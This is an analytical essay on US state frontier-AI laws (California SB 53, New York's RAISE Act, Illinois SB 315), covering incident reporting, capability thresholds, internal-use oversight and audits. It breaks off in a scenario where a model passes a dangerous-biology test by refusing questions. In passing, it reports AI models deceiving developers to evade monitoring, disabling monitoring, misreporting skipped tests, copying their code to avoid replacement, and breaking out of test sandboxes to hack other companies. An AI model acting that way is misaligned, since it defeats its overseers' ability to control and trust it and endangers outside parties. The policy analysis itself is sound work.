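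Some of the new exclusions are better grounded in the technology. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). This puts the working group's idea of marginal risk into the statute. It also preserves a distinction from Anthropic's 2023 policy, which left rival language models out of its baseline. A developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. It also can't easily argue that the pieces of the answer were already scattered across published papers, since a model that assembles them has produced something in a different form.

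The other exclusions cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

One change widened the definition to include smaller disasters. The July amendments lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people, the figure in the bill in print on 8 July, to more than 50. The committee did not explain the new figure, and the September cuts left it unchanged. The lower threshold has a limited effect on the law because nobody can forecast the toll of an AI-assisted attack precisely enough to distinguish a risk to 60 people from a risk to 110.

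### Which incidents reach the state

The definition of a critical safety incident changed more than any other, mostly by requiring that somebody had already suffered harm.

| Event | July 2025 text | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
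| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

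A security engineer would count the theft of a model's weights as an incident in itself and want the authorities warned before anyone is hurt. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft until it has led to an injury, a death or a catastrophe.

The trade groups had pointed out a technical problem with incident reporting, that a developer can't report on models that other people have modified and run. The new wording doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because the duty to report now depends on whether the theft of a model led to an injury. A company can usually investigate a break-in on its own servers, but it may never learn that a copy of the stolen model injured someone on another continent months later.

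The requirement to report threshold crossings came from the committee itself. Its July analysis cites two warnings that companies had published voluntarily. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The July amendment would have required companies to tell the Attorney General when a model crossed such a threshold. The final law dropped this requirement, though a company may still disclose a crossing in a transparency report.

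The clause on deception fared better. It separates a model that deceives its developer in ordinary operation from one that does so in a test built to draw the behaviour out. The committee described several experiments of the second kind, including one in which a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. These results are useful, and if a company had to report each one to the state, it could have less to report by testing less. The exception for such tests is also fairly narrow. It covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would not apply if a model disabled its monitoring during a test of its programming skills.

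Legislators later added the phrase about materially increased catastrophic risk, which gives the developer more room to decide that an episode was minor. But the phrase also helps limit reports of trivial episodes. A model that reports having run a test it skipped is arguably deceiving its developer too, and the state could do little with thousands of reports like that.

The whistleblower chapter has its own version of the definition, in which the theft of weights counts even if it leads only to property damage, rather than death or injury. This version also covers all foundation models, not just frontier ones. It helps determine which employees the chapter protects but doesn't affect what companies must report. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft.

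### From stating a threshold to describing an approach

SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No version of SB 53 contained a standard like that. The version that reached the committee in July did not mention capability thresholds either. It would have required developers to describe their testing procedures and safeguards, but not the test results that would make them act.

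The committee considered this a gap. It wrote that thresholds were "ubiquitous" among developers and that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold to see whether the company's account was accurate. The July amendments therefore required a developer to describe, "in specific detail", the thresholds it used, how it would determine whether a model had reached them, and what it would do for each one. This put the if-then commitment of the voluntary policies into the bill. The company, rather than the state, would choose the thresholds and the responses.

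The law requires a framework that describes how the company *approaches* "defining and assessing thresholds" and "applying mitigations" based on the results. The final text drops the words "in specific detail" and the duty to state an action for each threshold. A framework "may include" tiered thresholds, as was already the case in July.

One company might write that if a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, it will not release the model until named safeguards have withstood attack by outside experts. Another might write that it sets thresholds using expert judgment and applies safeguards proportionate to the risk. Both would have described an approach, but a court could recognise some violations of the first company's framework, while the second company would have promised almost nothing that anyone could show it had broken.

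In September, legislators also made the duty to follow the framework more explicit, but this change is weaker than it looks because they let companies put less in the framework. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. The enrolled text added "comply with", and its penalty clause now also mentions a developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

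The trade groups opposed detail, arguing that the science of testing is young and that a company should not have to keep using an inferior safeguard just because its published protocol names it. That is a real technical concern, but the July text already addressed it by letting a developer change its protocol at any time, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The groups also worried that detailed descriptions would help attackers, but the bill already allowed redactions for security and trade secrets. The looser wording mainly adds protection from being held to specifics.

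The transparency report lost detail in the same way. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to say whether a model had reached a threshold, why its evidence supported its conclusions, and how it had decided to release the model. If outsiders had tested the model, the developer would also have had to disclose how long they had access, whether they were independent, and what it had forbidden them to say. The law requires summaries of the assessments and results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could summarize a week of restricted access and three months of open-ended testing in much the same way.

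The trade groups wanted to drop the new report and rely on model cards, the documents that companies already publish with their models. Under the law, a model card that contains the required information counts as the report. This is sensible in itself, because a second document would have repeated the same information.

Some of these changes came too quickly for the bill's own supporters to keep up. The September floor analysis reprints a letter in which the sponsors say that section 22757.12(c)(3) makes companies explain their reasoning about safety. By then that paragraph contained the rule about model cards, and the duty to explain a release decision was gone. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, since the amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

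The shutdown requirement also weakened and then disappeared. Critics had called SB 1047's shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. The July text of SB 53 avoided both objections by requiring a developer to say only whether it *could* promptly shut down the copies it owned and controlled. The enrolled law does not mention shutdown. A framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but the developer can decide whether to include shutting down a model.

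### Internal use and the security of weights

The working group had warned that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive and to circumvent oversight, and that companies therefore need controls on what happens internally as well as on what they release. SB 53 retains this point by requiring a developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. Internal use is therefore a separate decision point, as it was in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

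The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, on a schedule stated in days. The law instead requires them to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

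There is a reasonable case for keeping the internal-use summaries confidential, since thieves and foreign governments would be interested in what an unreleased model can do and where its controls are weak. Confidentiality might also make the summaries more candid. But while the law lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, it does not extend that permission to the internal-use summaries. The yearly public report on incidents does not have to cover them either. The trade groups still opposed the arrangement in September, calling a summary every three months unnecessary and warning that criminals might obtain the information.

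SB 53 keeps the passage on model weights almost word for word. A framework has to cover cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This preserves the distinction between hackers and insiders, who require different defences. The limit to unreleased weights makes sense because a company that has published its weights has nothing left to protect. The definition of catastrophic risk also still mentions storage, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the law while stored unused on a server.

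The trade groups compared publishing these practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. The law now requires only a description of the company's approach and permits redactions, which should address that concern. Most companies had disclosed little about weight security under the White House commitments, so even a general description would give outsiders more information than they had before. The requirement is weaker in combination with the incident rules, which don't require a company to tell the state when its weight protections fail.

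### Who can check

The July text would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have looked for substantial noncompliance with the company's protocol and listed any part of the protocol that was not "stated clearly enough to determine" whether the company had complied. The list was a clever way to address vague protocols, because it would have put a company's indefinite promises on record. The Attorney General would have received a summary of each audit.

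The committee relied heavily on the working group in its case for audits, but it blurred the distinction between evaluating models and auditing compliance. The passages it quoted are largely about third-party evaluation, in which independent experts probe models for risks that their developers have missed. But the committee's clause provided for a compliance audit, which compares a company's conduct with the company's own document. A developer with a poor protocol could get a clean report by following it perfectly. The bill did require at least one person on each audit to have technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, but their task was still to check compliance.

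People who commented on the working group's draft had pointed out that AI auditing was immature, with few standards and limited access to models. The committee's answer was to wait until 2030 so that a market could develop. Legislators removed the audit clause anyway. Removing it does not seem to address any technical concern that a delay of more than four years had not, and the committee noted that the clause had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

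Outside evaluators also lost proposed whistleblower protections. In July the whistleblower chapter protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members, and stopped developers from using contracts to silence firms that assessed their models. The law protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted that outside red-teamers and auditors therefore have no protection under the chapter. The trade groups had argued that extending the word "employee" to contractors could cause them to be misclassified in other contexts, and had suggested using a new term, such as "covered person", to include both. Legislators adopted a new term but left contractors out of it.

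Employees have more protection than the narrow definition suggests. The working group had observed that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy might not break any law, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. SB 53 makes it a violation of law for a company not to follow its framework. California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees in any job to report violations of the act.

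Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. From 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them. The trade groups had argued that an office without AI expertise should not redefine a law's scope, and a technology department is better suited to that work. But the working group wanted thresholds that the state could update readily, and changing them by statute is slow. Even under the old power, the Attorney General would have needed further legislation to bring in smaller developers or those well behind the frontier.

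On company size, the bill moved away from its expert advice in July and further away in September. The committee added a revenue test of $100 million, a figure it took from a proposal by Anthropic, and cited the working group's doubts about compute as its reason. But the working group had also cautioned against this kind of test. Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million. Trade groups had complained throughout that the bill regulated developers by size, and they quoted the working group's warning in their arguments to legislators. That objection did not succeed, nor did other requests from opponents, including one for a clear statement that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified.

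The July text set penalties ranging from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death or catastrophe. The final law lowered the maximum to $1 million but applied it to every kind of violation, and it removed the 30 days that developers would have had to correct a minor first offence. The trade groups had asked for 60 days, and in September they complained that a developer could be fined $1 million for what might be a paperwork error. Such a fine is unlikely because the law requires penalties to be set by severity.

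### Disclosure as evidence

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, mainly criticized the law's enforcement. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it argued that the law requires companies to follow their own commitments but "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI said the state would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

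Defenders of the law see it as a way to learn what to regulate. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, gives the full argument. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which the state risks acting too early or too late. To ease this dilemma, the state lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later. Several of these writers have a stake in the approach. Singer was an author of the California Report, and Cuéllar was one of its leaders. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and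 Michael Chen, another contributor, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system.

This is a good argument for letting companies write their own thresholds. If nobody knows which test best predicts whether a model could help to build a weapon, the state will learn more from five companies using five tests than from one test fixed by statute, provided that each company describes its test in enough detail to compare. The argument does not justify the narrow definition of an incident. A state that wants evidence should also want reports of failures that hurt nobody, because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. The working group made this point when it praised reporting systems in other fields for collecting "near misses". The argument also does not explain why legislators dropped the disclosures about evaluators' independence,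 which would have helped readers decide how far to trust the evidence.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues report that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an incident would meet the law's test for loss of control only if it killed or injured someone. It might still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk, but a model can break into a database without deceiving its developer. The Carnegie report accordingly lists better information on serious incidents among California's remaining needs, along with a stronger evaluation system and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

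Much also depends on choices officials are making now. Singer, Bateman and colleagues single out which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort the incident reports it receives. The decision on detail could repair some of the damage done in September 2025. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", and if the office treated a framework without identifiable thresholds as noncompliant, companies would have to be more specific. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, because the legislature considered requiring specific detail and then removed the requirement. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on scope are due by 1 January 2027, when the state must also begin its yearly reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints.

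Newsom has meanwhile moved back towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that he had ordered new safety rules reviving parts of the bill, amid alarm over incidents involving rogue AI. In October, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) counted California among the governments that want mandatory AI audits, and reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If those steps lead to compulsory audits, California could have them before 2030, the audit date that Wiener had accepted in July 2025 and that legislators removed within two months.

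## New York's RAISE Act: its own definitions replaced by California's

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, almost three months before California's legislators settled the final wording of SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will contain little of what the legislature passed.

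New York's procedure explains how this happened. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how a governor who wants changes can negotiate "chapter amendments". The governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature then passes a second bill that rewrites it. The text Hochul signed in December was therefore still the June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Legislators introduced the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repeals the first text entirely and substitutes one built on SB 53. (The first text was to take effect ninety days after signing, which was 19 March, so on a literal reading it was in force for eight days.)

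Much of the June text had already come from California. Its terms "safety and security protocol" and "critical harm", its threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and its 72-hour reporting deadline all match those in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The advocacy group Encode defended RAISE by arguing that its drafters had learned from industry's complaints about SB 1047, since the new bill created no regulator and did not make developers liable for the misuse of derivative models.

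The sponsors had also removed three provisions from their own bill before it passed in June. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March, protected whistleblowers, required annual compliance audits, and required developers to write protocols specific enough for a third party to check. Bores's office said New York labor law already covered most, if not all, of the whistleblower section, according to MultiState.

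### The terms side by side

| | June 2025 text, signed in December | Amendment, signed in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Who has the main duties | A developer that has spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million |
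| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| What a developer reports | Safety incidents, including some that hurt nobody | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them |
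| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A protocol had to describe reasonable protections, including cybersecurity against "sophisticated actors", that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if they worked. A framework has to cover California's ten topics, but the law sets no comparable standard for what the company writes under each.

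The more technical loss was in testing, where the amendment dropped two of the June text's requirements. The first was that a developer describe how it tested whether people could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model. Any of these can make a model more dangerous in use than it appeared in the laboratory. Computing power matters because many models perform better when they can work on a problem for longer, so a test with little computing power can understate what they can do. The second requirement was that developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

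California's wording added capability thresholds, which are central to the companies' own policies and which the June text never mentioned. It also added outside assessment and regular summaries of the risks of internal use.

The two definitions of an incident differ most over near misses. Under the original bill, a "safety incident" could be the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Any of these counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The item on autonomous behaviour is very broad, and the bill did not explain what evidence would be enough. But the bill would have required developers to report a serious theft of weights before anyone was hurt, whereas the amendment repeats California's condition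 that the theft must have led to death or injury.

Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in 2026 in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Such a breakout would probably have counted as a critical failure of controls under the June text. Under the amendment, as in California, a developer would usually not have to report it if nobody was hurt.

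New York kept its 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is useful because a company may suspect a break-in long before it can prove one. But under California's definition, the deadline applies to far fewer events than it would have under New York's original one.

### The ban on deploying dangerous models

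The June text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban put the "then" half of an if-then commitment into law, so a bad result would have a consequence. Because it applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, a developer could still release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough.

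The wording only partly worked. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and unlike SB 1047 it gave courts no list of factors to weigh, so a developer about to release a model could not have known what a judge would consider unreasonable. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the bill for giving the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what the word meant. That overstates the problem, since the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge.

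The text of the ban did not require the developer to have judged a model too risky, although MultiState describes it that way. A developer could therefore have broken the law through an honest mistake. A ban on releasing models that fail the developer's own tests would have been easier to obey and enforce, but it would have rewarded companies for setting easy tests.

Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, points out that California's language does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails its safety tests. However, a company that promises in its framework to withhold such a model has to keep that promise or risk a penalty. The June text also let the attorney general ask a court for an order, which could have stopped a release, while the amended act mentions only civil penalties.

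Under a different ban in the amendment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs.

### Distilled models as a legal category

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires much of the larger one's ability. This takes far less computation, so the smaller model can fall below a threshold based on training compute. The June text therefore counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model met the main threshold and the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

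Lapowsky reports that the clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models this way. When Hochul proposed removing it, one of Lapowsky's sources said, "They just let China off the hook." The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers and academics, warned that under the same clause the act would regulate anyone who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model.

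Both sides overlooked the definition of a large developer. The act's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model, and had trained no other frontier models, would have had no duties even though its model counted as a frontier model. DeepSeek would have been covered only if its total spending on such computing passed $100 million. The distillation clause would mainly have covered the cheaper versions that large developers make of their own best models. Those are worth covering, but they were not the usual reason given for the clause.

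Other parts of the definition would have been hard to apply. The new model had to be smaller than the original and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the bill did not say how to measure similarity. A company that distils a competitor's closed model may not know that model's size or training cost. The definition covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers, so it might not have covered a developer that used the larger model to grade the smaller one's attempts. It also did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, because the original had to meet the main compute threshold.

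Most of these faults could have been fixed, for example by defining "covered developer" separately for distilled models, but the amendment dropped the category instead.

### Spending on computing against revenue

The $100 million test was based on the idea that a company's spending on training better indicates the danger of its models than its revenue does. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenue.

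The drafters valued computing at average published US cloud prices, so a company could not avoid the law by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. But they counted only the final training run, which leaves out experiments and failed attempts, and they let the developer make the estimate. They also fixed the threshold at $100 million, so as computing became cheaper, a company could have trained larger models without reaching it.

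Revenue is easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts, and it is a fair guide to which companies can afford a compliance department. It is a poor guide to danger, particularly for a well-funded startup that has trained a frontier model but sold very little. Under the amendment, as in California, such a startup has only the lighter duties and does not face the attorney general's penalties. MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is probably right for the established companies.

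### What New York kept and added

The sponsors won back some specificity. California's law requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. This partly reverses the California legislators' removal of the words "in specific detail" from SB 53. Since a company must also comply with its framework, each added detail gives the attorney general something to enforce.

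The larger addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees cybersecurity at financial institutions. The office receives incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risk, and may share both with other government bodies. California's law gives no such permission for the summaries. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to send the summaries on a schedule other than every three months. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

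The office can also make rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. Besides implementing the act, the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to explain what "in detail" means, or to require reports of model weight thefts that injured nobody. It would have more trouble restoring the deployment ban, because the additional requirements the act mentions all concern information.

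The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has little track record so far. Spangler reported in September 2026 that its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. Hochul said the state could also investigate a "kill switch", an idea that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

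### Who wanted California's text

Hochul explained in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a fair criticism of "unreasonable risk" and of parts of the incident definition, but it fits the testing clause poorly, since that clause was more specific than what replaced it.

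The memo also addressed a problem that trade groups had raised in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes Hochul's promise that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its knowledge. The amendment's reporting section has no such provision, although it lets a developer amend a report later.

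Industry opposition began before the bill passed. The trade association NetChoice asked Hochul for a veto, arguing in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and misplace liability on developers. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic called some key definitions overly broad or unclear and saw a real risk to smaller companies. His criticism of the definitions was reasonable, but his worry about smaller companies is less convincing because the duties began at $100 million of spending on computing.

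In December 2025 Hochul opened negotiations by crossing out the whole bill and substituting SB 53 almost verbatim. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the industry association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Tech:NYC had said publicly that it wanted RAISE to look more like California's law. Supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul, including $250,000 at a fundraiser that Bores held, according to Lapowsky. In the same week, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

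None of this proves why Hochul chose SB 53. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect government decisions, and the source who believed the committee had "scared her" called this a gut reaction. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC preferred some of RAISE's language to California's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. If they are right, Hochul chose California's language partly because it was convenient to copy a finished law.

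### The first law as a template

New York's choice supports the claim that states copy the first law enacted regardless of its technical merit, at least for the definition of an incident. Hochul's complaint about specificity does not explain why developers should have to report stolen weights only after the theft leads to an injury, a condition New York adopted along with the rest of SB 53.

Being first was only part of SB 53's advantage. New York's sponsors borrowed heavily from SB 1047 even though it never became law. SB 53 offered a governor a text that another large state had enacted and much of the industry could accept, so it is hard to separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being mild. Some of what New York copied, including the clauses on thresholds and internal use, was also better than what it had.

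Common terms let a company write one framework for both states and train its staff to recognise one kind of incident. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed similar laws in two large states. Regulators can also compare reports that use the same categories. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have.

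But New York could have kept most of these benefits while requiring more. If it had adopted California's definition of an incident and added thefts that hurt nobody, companies would have sent a few extra reports to New York and the same reports to California. The 72-hour deadline already works this way, since a company that meets it will also meet California's. The deployment ban is a harder case because a company can hardly launch a model nationally and leave out New York, so one state's view of unreasonable risk could have decided which models the whole country got.

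One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul's proposal would turn SB 53 from a floor into a ceiling. After the compromise, Bores told City & State that the sponsors had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York did go further than California on deadlines, detail and oversight, but it still uses California's definitions of a dangerous model and a reportable incident. Illinois later started from the same terms and added the compulsory audits that both California and New York had dropped.

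## Illinois: from testing a model to auditing compliance

Before any state required audits, developers let outsiders test some of their models, a practice called third-party evaluation. Research groups such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have tested models before release, looking for dangerous capabilities or trying to break the safeguards. Where no law requires such testing, the developer decides which model the evaluators see, for how long, and often what they may publish.

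Those terms can determine the result. To measure a dangerous capability, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or permission to fine-tune the refusals away. To test the safeguards, they need the product as customers will get it. They also need the right to publish findings the developer dislikes, and enough time, because people get better at drawing out a model's abilities with practice.

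They also need a lot of computing. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. OpenAI paid for the credits METR used. Few research groups could afford such a bill, and a group that depends on a developer's credits has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

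Even on good terms, evaluators can reach only limited conclusions. If they get a model to write a workable plan for making a nerve agent, they know it has that capability, but if they fail, they know only that this team, with this access, couldn't elicit it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Still, evaluators are trying to find out whether the model is dangerous, whereas a compliance auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own documents require.

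### What the Illinois act requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Most of it, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, comes from California's SB 53.

Illinois uses the same reporting deadlines as New York. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

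*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reports, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk have no later starting date, so those duties begin then. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, which the law firm Cooley gives as the effective date of the law as a whole. The delay for frameworks matters little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to publish them.

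The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. From 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore examine how a company handles incidents only as far as its framework describes this. (The act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not directly cover.)

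The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

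In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible managers have real authority. The auditor must also set out its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

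A developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

### Ten days of drafting

Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed audits of large frontier developers in another Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the version that led to the law. Her *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) replaced the whole text of an older bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate adopted this and three further amendments on 21 May and passed the bill the same day by 52–5. The House passed it by 110–0 on 27 May.

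| | Text of 11 May | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result |
| Standard for the audit | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
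| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| Auditor's methods | Not in the report | In the report |
| What the state can obtain on request | Report with only the redactions that federal law requires | Report with the redactions allowed in the public version |

The bill's first version put too few limits on who could be an auditor. John Curran, a Republican senator, complained in committee that he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job. Capitol News Illinois reports that the later amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, an advocacy group. Most of these changes made the audit more credible, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

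The change to the state's access made the audit less useful. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body now has an explicit right to an unredacted report, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General might still obtain it in a lawsuit, and the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. But the office would have to decide whether to sue based on a report from which the company had removed what it considered sensitive. Protecting confidential information is a weak reason for the change, since the act already trusts the same officials with confidential summaries of internal-use risk. Capitol News Illinois lists the people who requested amendments without saying who requested which, so it is unclear which of them, if any, wanted this one.

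### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model on 500 questions about dangerous biology before release, and to treat a score below 60% as evidence that the model can't give expert-level help with a weapon. The company tests the version it plans to sell, which it has trained to refuse such questions. The model refuses half of them and scores 40%. A senior manager reviews the result, and the company publishes a summary and starts selling the model.

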